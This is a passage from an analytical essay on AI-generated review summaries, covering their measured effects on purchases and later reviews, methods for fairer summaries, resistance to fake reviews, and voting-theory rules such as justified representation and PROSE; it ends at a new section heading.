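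The choice of extreme cases matters even more when estimating the effect in ordinary use. In the first version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that about 4 per cent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised willingness to buy by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points (0.04 × 32).

Even the direction of that estimate may be wrong. With the Llama models and GPT-3.5, about 7 per cent of summaries turned a positive review neutral or negative. If those put buyers off by the same amount, summaries would reduce purchases by about one point on average, with poor products gaining customers and good ones losing them. These figures are for summaries of single reviews, whereas a shopper usually sees one summary of many reviews, next to a star rating and a price. Alessa and colleagues accept that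 their results don't show how often such changes in behaviour happen.

### Purchases on real sites

Summaries also seem to increase sales of some products. In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found that hotel summaries raised purchase rates. Summaries were particularly effective when they offered insights that didn't duplicate the human reviews. Customers preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read, so summaries may not need to flatter a hotel to increase its bookings.

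In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly divided 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling site into seven groups of about 22,000. One group saw no summary and bought 60 cars during the nine-month experiment. The other six groups saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and that was unlabeled, credited to a human editor, or credited to AI. The table shows how many cars each of these six groups bought.

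| Content of the summary | No label | Human editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | 70 | 97 | 38 |
| Strengths only | 85 | 110 | 87 |

An unlabelled summary of strengths and weaknesses made no clear difference. The group that saw it bought 70 cars, compared with 60 in the group without a summary. With so few purchases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20% decrease to a 60% increase. But the groups that saw only strengths bought 94 cars on average, about one and a half times as many as the group without a summary.

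The AI label nearly halved purchases when the summary included weaknesses, but hardly changed them when it didn't. Choi and colleagues think readers assume the AI has read many reviews, so they take any weakness it lists to be widespread. But users who saw the AI-labelled list of strengths and weaknesses made more appointments with dealers than those who saw it unlabelled (2,164 against 1,752), perhaps because they wanted to check the weaknesses for themselves.

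Choi and colleagues conclude that regulators should be flexible about labelling. However, they measured sales, not whether buyers were happy with their cars, which cost about $62,000 on average. Some of the people who didn't buy may have avoided a car they would have regretted. More worryingly, the results imply that a site that has to label its summaries as AI-generated could sell more than twice as many cars by leaving out the cars' weaknesses.

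Hotel customers may be wary of AI summaries. *Unpacking the impact of AI vs. human-generated review summary* (Jia, Chi and Chi, 2024) reports three experiments in which 764 people considered imaginary bookings. They trusted summaries more when a human had written them, and that trust made them more willing to book.

*Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found that Amazon's summaries encouraged purchases, more so for search products than for experience products. Buyers can largely check the quality of a search product in advance, such as a memory card with a stated capacity, but they have to use an experience product, such as a perfume, to judge it.

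*AI now decides which product reviews shoppers see and how they read* (Drecksler, 2026) relays a Business Insider article about studies in which summaries increased people's intention to buy electronics and appliances but made no difference for restaurants and hotels. That fits the distinction between search and experience products, but it conflicts with the increase in hotel purchases on Trip.com. The Trip.com result deserves more weight for hotels because it is based on actual purchases, though a summary could help people complete a booking without making the hotel more appealing.

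### Fewer reviews read, more hotels compared

Tripadvisor defends its summaries by saying that travellers can click through to the reviews behind them. But Wang and colleagues found that people with access to summaries on Trip.com read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead.

Reading summaries instead of reviews may be a sensible use of time. Someone who compares ten hotels briefly may choose better than someone who studies two, provided that the summaries include whatever would have ruled a hotel out. For the invented hotel, six of 100 reviews report illness, which makes it the sixth most common theme. Someone who reads ten reviews at random has a 48 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six, and someone who reads five has a 27 per cent chance. Someone who reads only a summary of the five most common themes will not learn about the illness.

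### Lower ratings on Ctrip

*AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and colleagues of what happens after the stay, published in *Tourism Management* in August 2026. Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency owned by the same company as Trip.com, began adding summaries to selected hotels in late 2023. It started at different times in different cities, so the researchers could compare hotels in five cities before and after the change, using hotels that didn't have summaries yet as a control group.

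After the summaries appeared, guests' ratings were lower on average and varied more. The researchers interpret this as a sign that guests were less satisfied with their booking decisions. The hotels may not have become worse, since a guest can be disappointed by an ordinary room after reading about an exceptional one.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a separate randomized experiment. Participants who saw positively biased summaries expected more from their trip. The summaries had more effect on expectations about things like noise or service, where travellers must rely on other people's experience, and little effect on expectations about objective facts, such as the distance to a place, which travellers can check on a map.

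The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but it measured expectations before a trip, while the lower ratings came from other people after real stays. Ratings could also fall even if the summary disappointed nobody, because satisfied guests might see a glowing summary and decide they have nothing to add, while dissatisfied guests still complain. At the invented hotel, excluding the fake reviews, 86 guests gave four stars and six gave one star. If a quarter of the satisfied guests stopped posting, the average would fall from 3.80 to 3.74 and the standard deviation would rise from 0.74 to 0.84. Both changes are in the same direction as those on Ctrip.

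### The reviews people write afterwards

Summaries seem to affect who writes reviews, but studies disagree about which guests stop. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues compared Tripadvisor and Expedia reviews of the same 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York. Tripadvisor introduced summaries in November 2023, while Expedia had none. Over the next three months, the number of new reviews on Tripadvisor fell by 18 per cent relative to Expedia. Average ratings rose by 0.056 stars, and reviews became about 4 per cent shorter, though the evidence for the change in length is weak.

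Cheng and colleagues think that some people see no need to write a review when a summary already covers the subject. In support of this, the number of reviews fell more where the summary drew on many earlier reviews (about 22 per cent) than where it drew on few (13 per cent). The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars. If each missing complaint would have been about three stars below the average, the 1.2-point fall would raise the average rating by 0.036 stars, nearly two-thirds of the observed increase.

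Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the increase to imitation, since later reviews were closer to the summaries in topic and tone. This rise in similarity was statistically significant but very small, at 0.007 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They say that inexperienced reviewers were mainly responsible, but the estimates for inexperienced and experienced reviewers were almost the same (0.006 and 0.005).

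Another study that Nordqvist describes found a steeper fall in the number of reviews, 27.5 per cent, after Tripadvisor introduced summaries in Singapore. In this case, however, favourable reviews declined most. The people who still wrote reviews gave slightly lower ratings, and their reviews became longer and more specific.

The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement over ratings. A traveller can read a summary on Tripadvisor, then book through Expedia and leave a disappointed review there. Ratings would then fall on both sites, and Cheng and colleagues' method would subtract the shared fall. The 0.056-star increase they found is therefore compatible with some of the disappointment that the Ctrip researchers propose.

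Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found that review summaries for women's sweaters on Amazon led to more reviews but had no significant effect on ratings. The summaries may have increased sales, so there were more buyers to write reviews.

Some reviewers also try to post something different from the summary. In *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese travel sites. When a site summarized only the text of reviews, a larger share of reviewers added pictures, and text-only reviews contained more new information. When a site summarized text and pictures together, more reviewers used text alone, and the pictures that others posted became more novel. These contributions would add details that a summary of common themes lacks, but a system that selects by frequency would probably leave them out again.

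### The feedback loop

Later reviews become the source opinions for the next summary, so an error could reinforce or correct itself. Suppose the invented hotel's summary praises the rooms and omits the illness. Travellers then expect a very good hotel, an effect the Ctrip researchers measured in their randomized experiment, at least for summaries with a positive bias. More travellers also book, as the Trip.com experiment found for summaries in general.

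The guests then compare the stay with what they expected. This is the least certain link, because the Ctrip study measured expectations and ratings in different people. To measure it directly, researchers would have to randomly show or withhold a summary, ask travellers what they expect, and collect the same travellers' ratings after the stay.

Some of the guests then write reviews. Several studies have measured how summaries affect these reviews, with opposite results. If the pattern in Cheng and colleagues' data holds, complaints become rarer. At a hotel with fewer than four stars, six reports of illness in 100 reviews would fall to about four, and the next summary would be even less likely to mention them. If the pattern from Singapore holds, favourable reviews become rarer. In the extreme case where all the missing reviews are favourable, the six reports would make up about 8 per cent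 of reviews, and the next summary would be a little more likely to mention them.

Reviews from disappointed guests could correct the summary too, but only if the guests complain about the same thing. A guest who gives three stars instead of four and writes "not as special as I expected" lowers the star average without adding to any theme, so the rating would fall while the summary stayed just as positive.

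The last step, in which the changed reviews alter the next summary, follows from how these systems work, but neither study that Nordqvist describes followed the whole loop over the long term. The effect would also take time to appear, because Tripadvisor's summaries use reviews from the past 12 months. At a hotel with a steady flow of reviews, only about a quarter of those would date from after the launch by the end of Cheng and colleagues' three-month period.

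A fall in honest reviewing would also give fake reviews more weight, because people who are paid to write them have no reason to stop. Cheng and colleagues found that reviews written in response to a request or incentive declined less than unprompted ones. If the invented hotel lost 18 per cent of its honest reviews and none of its eight fakes, the fakes' share would rise from 8 to 9.6 per cent. If it lost 27.5 per cent of its honest reviews, the share would reach 10.7 per cent.

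## Methods that keep more views in the summary

Researchers have tried to make summaries fairer by retraining the model, by setting the balance of opinions before the model writes, and by choosing more carefully which opinions it reads. Most of these methods improve scores on the measures their designers chose. But few designers tested them on views as rare as the six reports of illness, and some methods that would help get those reports into the summary would also help six fake reports from a rival hotel.

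### Training on fairer and less fair summaries

FairPO, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025, changes the model itself. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that gives a model two answers to the same request and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In FairPO the answers are summaries, and the two in each pair have to differ clearly in fairness for the training to work.

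FairPO creates contrasting summaries for training by altering the input. The model first summarizes the full set of documents, and software identifies the groups that the summary covers most and least. The model then writes a second summary after the software removes a tenth of the documents, all from the most covered group, and a third with the same share removed from the least covered group instead. The three summaries are compared on Equal Coverage, which measures how evenly a summary covers the groups. The model learns to imitate the best one and avoid the worst.

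Each example also gets its own weight in training. For an example to imitate, the weight is the average over all groups of

weight = 2 / (1 + (O / U)^(C / τ))

O and U measure how strongly the model's recent summaries have overrepresented and underrepresented the group. C is positive if this summary favours the group and negative if it neglects it, and τ controls how strongly the weights react. Suppose τ is 1 and recent summaries have underrepresented dissatisfied customers twice as strongly as they have overrepresented them, so O / U is 0.5. A summary that favours these customers (C = 1) gets a weight of 1.33 for this group, while one that neglects them (C = −1) gets 0.67. The formula for examples to avoid swaps O and U. The model therefore learns most from examples that counteract its usual bias.

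Li and colleagues tested FairPO on small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, using sets of eight Amazon reviews and sets of 20 or 30 tweets. The table shows the average results for the three models. Another language model judged which summaries were more relevant, and the last column shows the percentage of comparisons that the changed model's summary won minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Equal Coverage (0 is best) | Coverage Parity (0 is best) | Relevance, wins minus losses |
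|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.051 | 0.014 | – |
| Instruction to be fair | 0.048 | 0.008 | −25 |
| Ordinary DPO on fairness | 0.045 | 0.009 | +7 |
| FairPO | 0.042 | 0.005 | +8 |

FairPO reduced the models' overall bias towards particular groups by two-thirds, but made individual summaries only 17 per cent more even. Much of the reduction in overall bias came from the weights. Without them, overall bias (Coverage Parity) was about 60 per cent worse, while the evenness of individual summaries (Equal Coverage) was at most 5 per cent worse. FairPO did not measurably reduce fluency, relevance or factual accuracy, whereas instructing Gemma to be fair made its summaries much worse.

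The evidence from human judgments is weaker. Annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and ordinary DPO's in nine. Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a simple sign test gives a 12 per cent probability of a split at least that uneven by chance. Because the comparison was with DPO, it doesn't show how much fairer people would find FairPO's summaries than the original model's.

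FairPO may do little for very small groups. It builds training examples by removing documents, but only from groups that make up more than a tenth of the set. It would therefore never remove the ill guests' reviews, which are 6 per cent of the hotel's total. Someone also has to label the groups before training.

### Counting before writing

In a simpler approach, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. On one of their two datasets, the share of unfair summaries rose by 5 percentage points for the smaller of two Llama models and by between 1 and 2 points for three other models. Only GPT-4o-mini improved, by about 1 point. Adding an instruction to think step by step helped it more, lowering its share of unfair summaries from 55 to 51 per cent.

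Separate software can also do the counting, instead of the model that writes the summary. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reduce each film review to verdicts on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. Software then found the set of verdicts that disagreed least with all the reviews, and a second model wrote the summary from that set. An LLM judge scored how well the summaries showed disagreement between critics, from 1 to 10. With the same method of writing, a small Llama model scored 1.2 when it worked from the raw reviews and 6.6 when it worked from the merged verdicts, while GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.4. Merging therefore seems most useful for weak models.

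Merging can give the same result as majority voting, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. At the hotel, calling the food good contradicts the six guests who fell ill, while calling it bad contradicts the 24 who praised it. If the software only adds up the disagreements, it chooses "good", and the model that writes the summary receives no information about the illness.

### Choosing which opinions the model reads

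When there are too many opinions to read, a random sample of 20 of the hotel's 100 reviews would miss all six ill guests a quarter of the time. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) use stratified sampling instead, which means choosing a sample with the same mix of opinions as the whole collection. Classifiers first label every opinion by sentiment, topic and emotion. In the fastest of the three versions, each label then gets a number of places:

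places = round(sample size × label's share of all opinions)

The software goes through the opinions in order of relevance and adds each one if all its labels still have places left. A slower version, KDE, doesn't fix the number of places. At each step it chooses from all the remaining opinions, increasingly favouring those that bring the sample's mix closer to that of the whole collection.

The table shows results for samples of 20 opinions, averaged over Amazon products, New York hotels and posts about the 2024 US election. Topic coverage compares the topics in the sample with those in the whole collection. The last column compares GPT-5's summary of the sample with its summary of the whole collection.

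| How the sample was chosen | Topic coverage (1 is best) | Similarity to full summary (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| KDE, by sentiment | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| KDE, by sentiment and topic | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| KDE, by sentiment, topic and emotion | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Balancing only praise and criticism covered the topics no better than chance. With all three labels, GPT-5 produced summaries close to those of the full collections from about 97.5 per cent less text. But the full summary is a questionable standard, because if it omits a rare complaint, a sample scores better when its summary omits that complaint too. Marozzo and Iannicelli leave minority views and safety issues to future work.

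These need separate attention because the rounding rule can exclude rare labels entirely. In a sample of 20, a label with 6 per cent of the opinions gets one place, but a label with less than 2.5 per cent gets none. Suppose two of the ill guests sound angry, two disgusted and two sad, and no other guests express these emotions. Each emotion then has 2 per cent of the reviews, so none of the six reviews can enter the sample. A random sample would include at least one of them three times out of four.

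The relevance score could also favour fake reviews, because it counts how often a review uses the most common topic words. Zhai and Ching found that fakes on Amazon mention more common themes than honest reviews. Nobody has tested the sampler on known fakes, but it would probably pick them first among reviews with the same labels.

### Tying each statement to reviews

Other systems keep a link between each statement and the reviews behind it. *MOSAIC* (Singh and Choudhari, 2026) describes one built at Viator, Tripadvisor's marketplace for tours. A language model lists the themes in the reviews, and software drops the rare ones and merges near-duplicates, with optional human checks. The model then rereads the reviews and extracts opinions on the remaining themes only. It does this three times, with the themes in a different order each time, because models tend to overlook items in some positions.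 A further step checks every opinion against the original review and rejects those the review doesn't support.

The software then groups similar opinions that share a theme and a sentiment, and passes on only three from each group. At the hotel, it would keep three of the 24 favourable comments about food, if they were all alike, and three of the six reports of illness. This rule helps a minority more than any of the methods above, but it works only if the illness reports fall under the theme of food, because the system would probably discard "illness" as too rare to be a separate theme.

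On real tour reviews, the grouping did not change the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries, but it raised a large Llama model's faithfulness score from 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1. Singh and Choudhari also ran an artificial test in which they repeated some of ten opinions up to 3,000 times and the rest five times. LLM judges found that removing the repetition substantially improved coverage and faithfulness. This test is extreme, but it resembles a consultation flooded with copied replies.

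Nayeem and Rafiei's system works from queries instead of themes. It retrieves ten review sentences for each query and turns them into one highlight, listed as a strength or a drawback. The researchers scored the highlights by counting the words they shared with professional hotel reviews. When GPT-4o-mini worked from retrieved sentences rather than the whole collection, its score rose from 19 to 31 out of 100 for drawbacks and from 30 to 36 for strengths. Retrieval helped more with drawbacks, which are easily lost in a long text.

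The queries came from the professional reviews, however, so the system was given the drawbacks to look for. Even then, its highlights had the right sentiment for only 45 to 58 per cent of the drawbacks, compared with 79 to 92 per cent of the strengths.

Nayeem and Rafiei also check each highlight automatically against its ten sentences. One check tests whether the highlight has the same sentiment as most of the sentences about that feature. If seven guests praised the food and three reported food poisoning, an accurate highlight about the poisoning would fail. A check like this accepts only what most people say, even when a link to the evidence could show that someone holds a different opinion.

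None of these studies measured whether its method narrows the gap that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found between minority and other opinions.

### Counts, links and a separate line for serious complaints

A platform can also leave the summary unchanged and add review counts beside it. The hotel's page might show "Staff praised in 46 of 100 reviews" and, on a separate line, "Illness after eating reported in 6 of 100 reviews", with each line linked to the reviews. Amazon already does part of this by letting shoppers tap a product attribute to see the reviews that mention it.

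The closest test of showing counts to readers involves star ratings. Baymard, a company that studies how people use websites, found that many participants distrusted an average rating when they couldn't see how many people had rated the product. Readers would probably also use counts beside the claims in a summary, but this finding doesn't show that they would make better choices.

Researchers have tested whether links to evidence help readers, mostly using AI answers to scientific questions. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a display that splits an answer into separate claims, counts the excerpts of each type of evidence and opens the source at the relevant passage. People who used it understood the evidence better, and the claims they rewrote were more specific and more faithful to it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a similar display with 26 people using a chatbot's answers in a writing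 task. They trusted the chatbot less when they could see the evidence for each claim, but they didn't rely on its answers significantly less, possibly because they had little time to learn the display.

In a test on live product pages, Viator showed its themes as buttons that bring up the matching reviews, which raised revenue per visitor by 1.5 per cent. Singh and Choudhari call this significant at a threshold of 10 per cent, which is looser than the usual 5. The result suggests that linking themes to reviews needn't reduce a platform's sales, but revenue is weak evidence of whether customers were better informed. The buttons in their example ("Amazing Sights", "Couple-friendly") are also all favourable.

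A separate line for serious complaints would most directly address the omissions that Which? found, but it seems to be untested. Best Buy and GetYourGuide reserve space for criticism, but they select the most frequent complaints, so a minor one such as slow check-in may take the space instead of a serious one. Platforms also have a reason to hesitate, since listing weaknesses in an AI-labelled summary reduced sales on the car-selling site.

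### Protecting minorities against resisting manipulation

Any rule that gives a small group more space also gives more space to a few planted opinions. Nobody appears to have tested how the main rules compare when some opinions are planted, so the comparison below is reasoned from an invented example. A blender has 100 reviews, of which 97 are from honest buyers who criticize it and three are from people the seller paid to praise it.

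If praise and criticism get equal space, the three paid reviews take up half the summary, and even one would have done so. Each of the three has about 32 times as much influence as an honest review.

If each view gets space in proportion to the number of reviews that express it, the three reviews get 3 per cent of the text, and the seller would need 97 such reviews to fill half. Gandhi and Hollenbeck's formula puts the cost of one fake review at $19.37 for a $25 product that costs $15 to make. Filling half the summary would therefore cost the seller $19.37 if every view got equal space and about $1,880 if space were proportional. But under proportional space, bought reviews can also shrink an honest minority's share. If the hotel bought 100 five-star reviews, the ill guests' share would fall from 6 to 3 per cent.

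Equal Coverage behaves differently from both. With two groups, its formula reduces to half the difference between their average coverage, so group size has no effect. Suppose 50 of the honest buyers complain about noise, 40 about leaks and 30 about the lid. A summary that mentions noise, leaks and the paid praise gets a nearly perfect score of 0.01, while one that mentions all three complaints scores 0.21, so the rule gives the paid reviews a third of the summary. If the complaints are scattered, with only ten buyers making each one, the summary of three complaints scores 0.05 and the one with the praise 0.13, so the rule leaves the praise out. Disagreement among honest buyers about what is wrong protects the summary in this case, and the platform can't control that.

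| Rule | Space for three planted reviews | Planted reviews needed for half the text | What identity checks must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each view | 50% | 1 | Keep out every fake |
| Space in proportion to numbers | 3% | 97 | Keep the share of fakes low |
| Equal Coverage | A third or none | Extra fakes gain nothing | Keep out every fake |

Viator's rule of three opinions per group falls between these. A thousand copies of one text count as no more than three opinions, so posting extra copies has no further effect. But if a forger writes a few reviews on each of several themes, all of them count in full.

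Judging opinions by their content could still discount genuine complaints and let forgeries through. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), which deals with reviews of scientific papers, has a model rate each opinion from 1 to 5 on how specific, rational, well supported and plausible it is. Vague praise from someone who never used the blender would score low. A furious guest's complaint might too, because the rationality rating covers whether the opinion is free of emotion, and a forger can improve a fake opinion's score by asking a chatbot for specific details. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes a filter against planted passages that are accurate but one-sided. It reduced the resulting bias in a chatbot's answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. But a filter like this could also remove the opinions of six guests who all report food poisoning, since those are one-sided too.

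Six invented reports can have exactly the same words as six real ones, so a rule that uses only the text must treat both sets alike. Telling them apart requires information about who wrote them.

### What an identity check can prove

Research on voting faces the same problem when people vote under several names. *Safe Voting* (2020) notes that earlier work on voting rules that cloned voters can't influence mostly proved such rules impossible. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a way around this that favors the status quo. If a share s of the voters may be fake, a proposal needs more than (1 + s) / 2 of the votes, so even if every fake voter supports it, more than half of the genuine voters must too. The genuine voters can reach that threshold by themselves only if s is below one third.

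A summariser could use the first part of this idea. If one review in ten may be fake, it should write "most guests" only when more than 55 per cent agree. Minority views are harder to protect, because a view found in less than 10 per cent of reviews could be entirely planted. To show from numbers alone that the six ill guests' reviews were not all fake, the hotel site would have to keep fakes below 6 per cent.

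Checking that a reviewer bought the product does not show that the review is honest. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch of Amazon's summaries that they use only reviews from verified purchases, and Amazon also gives such reviews more weight in its star ratings. But a paid reviewer who gets a refund has still made a verified purchase. The check does make each fake review more expensive, so it suits a proportional rule much better than a rule that a single fake can exploit.

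A site could save its strictest checks for the few opinions that get extra space. Before adding a line about illness, the hotel site could ask the six guests for booking references, which is far less work than checking all 100. It could then publish the result: "Six reviews report illness, four of them from guests with confirmed bookings." This would be harder in a public consultation, where a respondent who reports misconduct by an employer or an official may have good reason to stay anonymous.

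## Choosing representative statements by voting rules

Giving small groups extra space in a summary is risky because someone can fill that space by planting a handful of opinions. Voting theory suggests deciding in advance how many people must share a view before it is represented. The organizer then replaces the free-form summary with a short list of statements, chosen by a mathematical rule that guarantees some representation to every group of at least that size.

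### What justified representation guarantees

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, defined a guarantee of representation for large enough groups in committee elections where voters approve as many candidates as they like. In a list of opinions, statements take the place of candidates. If n people vote and the list has k places, the guarantee covers every group of at least n / k people who all approve the same statement. The list provides justified representation if at least one member of every such group approves something on it.

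Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to close a high street to cars, and the council wants to publish five statements. The threshold is 100 / 5 = 20 people. Seventy-two residents like the plan and approve five statements praising its effects on air, noise, safety, trees and cafés. Another 20 need to reach their homes by car and approve only a statement asking for permits. The last eight are shopkeepers who approve only a statement about deliveries.

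If the council picks the five statements with the most approvals, all five praise the plan and 28 people find nothing they agree with. Justified representation rules out that list, because the 20 residents who want permits reach the threshold. It allows a list with four statements of praise and one about permits. It doesn't guarantee the eight shopkeepers a statement, because a group of eight reaches the threshold only if the council publishes at least 13 statements. The hotel's six ill guests would need a list of at least 17.

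Even for the group of 20, the guarantee requires only that one member approve a statement on the list, and that statement needn't express the view the group shares. If one of the 20 also likes the trees, five statements of praise satisfy the rule without mentioning permits, because the other 19 are one person short of the threshold.

In practice, a simple algorithm does better than this minimum. It picks the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approved it, and repeats the process with the people who remain. In the example, it would choose one statement of praise, then one about permits, then one about deliveries. Aziz and colleagues prove that this algorithm always provides justified representation. If 20 people who approved the same statement were still unrepresented after five rounds, that statement would have had at least 20 approvals in every round. Each of the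 five winners would then have had at least 20 new supporters, which accounts for all 100 people, so no such group can remain.

Anyone with the votes can also test a finished list, while there is no comparable test for a free-form summary. For each statement left off the list, they count its supporters who approve of nothing on the list. The list fails if any count reaches 20.

### Letting a model write the candidates

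A vote among submitted comments can only choose wording that somebody wrote. Twenty people may all want permits but each describe them in a way the others would not approve. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to write new statements and predict how each participant would rate them.

To choose five statements for 100 people, the algorithm looks for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the list, assigns it to the 20 people predicted to like it most, and repeats the process with the other 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement. The last group consists of the 20 people left over, so if they have little in common, their statement may be a bland compromise.

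Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model writes and predicts perfectly, the list meets a stricter standard called balanced justified representation. Each statement must stand for the same number of people, here 20. There must also be no group of 20 or more people who would all give some other statement, written or unwritten, at least a certain rating while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The standard also prevents a single popular statement from standing for 72 people while the other four go to whoever is left, which the original rule allowed.

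Real models are imperfect, so the researchers tested both steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In August 2024, 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion and rated how well five sample statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by 0.93 points on average. When two people had rated the same statement differently, it correctly predicted who had rated it higher 83 per cent of the time.

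GPT-4o seems to have done much better than the general-purpose LLM judges in the DeliberationBank study. One likely reason is that it had far more information about each person, including long written answers and four other ratings. The opinions of someone who leaves a two-line hotel review would be harder to predict.

GPT-4o was worse at identifying which 20 people could agree on something. So Fish and colleagues used clustering software to group people with similar views, and asked the model only to write a statement for each group. They then kept the candidate statement with the best predicted ratings.

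### Eighty-four people out of 100

To test the finished list, the researchers asked a new sample of 100 US residents to rate its five statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request containing all the original answers. For each set of five, they then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Algorithm's list | GPT-4o's own list |
|---|---|---|
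| Captured "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Captured "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of the 100 people, 84 felt excellently or exceptionally represented, an impressive result on such a divisive subject. The matching helped, since it used the ratings themselves to find each person a suitable statement. But the single request did nearly as well, with 78 people, and the difference of six could be chance. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) also notes that participants liked the two kinds of list about equally.

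Fish and colleagues also looked for groups who would have been better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the algorithm's list and nine for GPT-4o's. Both are well below 20, so this check found no violation of the rule in either list, although an untested statement might have revealed one. The trial therefore shows that the method works on one topic, but gives only weak evidence that the algorithm improves on asking the model directly.

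The guarantees also depend on how many people's opinions the model reads. With 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee representation in every conceivable case if the model considers only 16 people at a time. For a consultation with 50,000 replies, the equivalent is 8,000 people. Fish and colleagues show that a random sample is enough if, roughly, people who agree on one thing tend to agree on others. The sample needn't grow with the number of participants, but it grows with about the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample by about 16.

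### Paying for statements by the word

A list of five statements sets the same threshold for a short complaint as for a long argument. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up that is also called *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. A group can claim a statement of c words if it has at least

c × n / B

members, rounded up, where n is the number of participants and B is the word limit. With 100 hotel reviews and a limit of 100 words, each guest in effect owns one word. The six ill guests can therefore claim a statement of six words, such as "We fell ill after eating here." Under the older rule they would have needed a list of 17 statements.

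As before, the guarantee covers at least one member of the group. That member must be matched with a statement that suits them as well as the claimed statement would suit the group's least satisfied member. The amount of text given to each opinion must also be proportional to the number of people who hold it. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the majority opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

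The algorithm starts at the highest rating and looks for a group of people who would all give the same statement that rating and whose combined word allowances cover its length. It assigns them the statement, uses up their allowances, and removes them from later rounds. When no remaining group has enough words for a statement at that rating, the algorithm accepts a slightly lower one, and it continues until everyone has a statement.

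Unlike the earlier proof, this one allows for mistakes by the model. Suppose that predicted ratings are wrong by at most β points, and that the model's statements may fall δ points short of the rating it aimed for. Suppose also that they attract at least a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would, when the best is sought only among statements up to a share μ of the permitted length. The guarantee then weakens in two ways:

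allowed shortfall in rating = 2β + δ

required group size = (c × n / B, rounded up) / (γ × μ)

The prediction error counts twice because the model may underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it gets. If γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.75, the ill guests' six-word statement needs ten supporters instead of six, so the guests lose their claim. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the allowed shortfall in rating.

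These formulas help identify which mistakes matter, but they can't guarantee that any particular list is representative. They depend on β, the largest error for any person and statement, which nobody can know for opinions that people haven't rated. Even if β were two points, the shortfall could be four, which is most of a six-point scale.

### Drug reviews and a town in Kentucky

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version, PROSE, which needs only the participants' texts and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words per list, and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. GPT-4o, given a separate prompt, scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's matched statement represented them.

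The table gives the average score and, in brackets, how often a sampled alternative statement revealed a violation of the guarantee. "Five statements" is PROSE with a fixed number of statements of any length.

| Opinions | PROSE | Five statements | Clustering | One GPT-4o request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 3.05 (31%) | 3.14 (30%) | 2.76 (65%) |
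| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 (14%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.10 (36%) |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 (10%) | 3.20 (20%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.75 (39%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 2.76 (22%) | 2.79 (37%) | 3.06 (13%) |

PROSE had the highest average score every time. The lists of five statements were two to three times as long but scored lower, apparently because five viewpoints couldn't cover everyone. This is a good reason to use more statements and make them shorter. Scores among the worst-served quarter of participants were also higher with PROSE, reaching up to about 3, compared with about 2 for most of the other methods.

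However, no person rated any of these lists. The scoring prompt and PROSE's predictions both come from GPT-4o, and Boehmer and colleagues report that the two correlate only weakly. The weak correlation makes the scorer more independent, but it also means at least one of the two must often mispredict what people would think. The violation rates also probably make PROSE look better than it is, because the alternatives came from statements it had already considered during its run.

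For the obesity drug, GPT-4o scored 3.15 when asked to guess what patients might say without seeing any reviews. That was better than its 2.75 after reading them and not significantly worse than PROSE. A list can apparently score fairly well by describing typical opinions, whether or not anyone in the data expressed them.

PROSE also takes a lot of time and computation. It took 31 to 65 minutes per list and read at least 9.6 million tokens, for no more than 80 people.

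### The Habermas Machine

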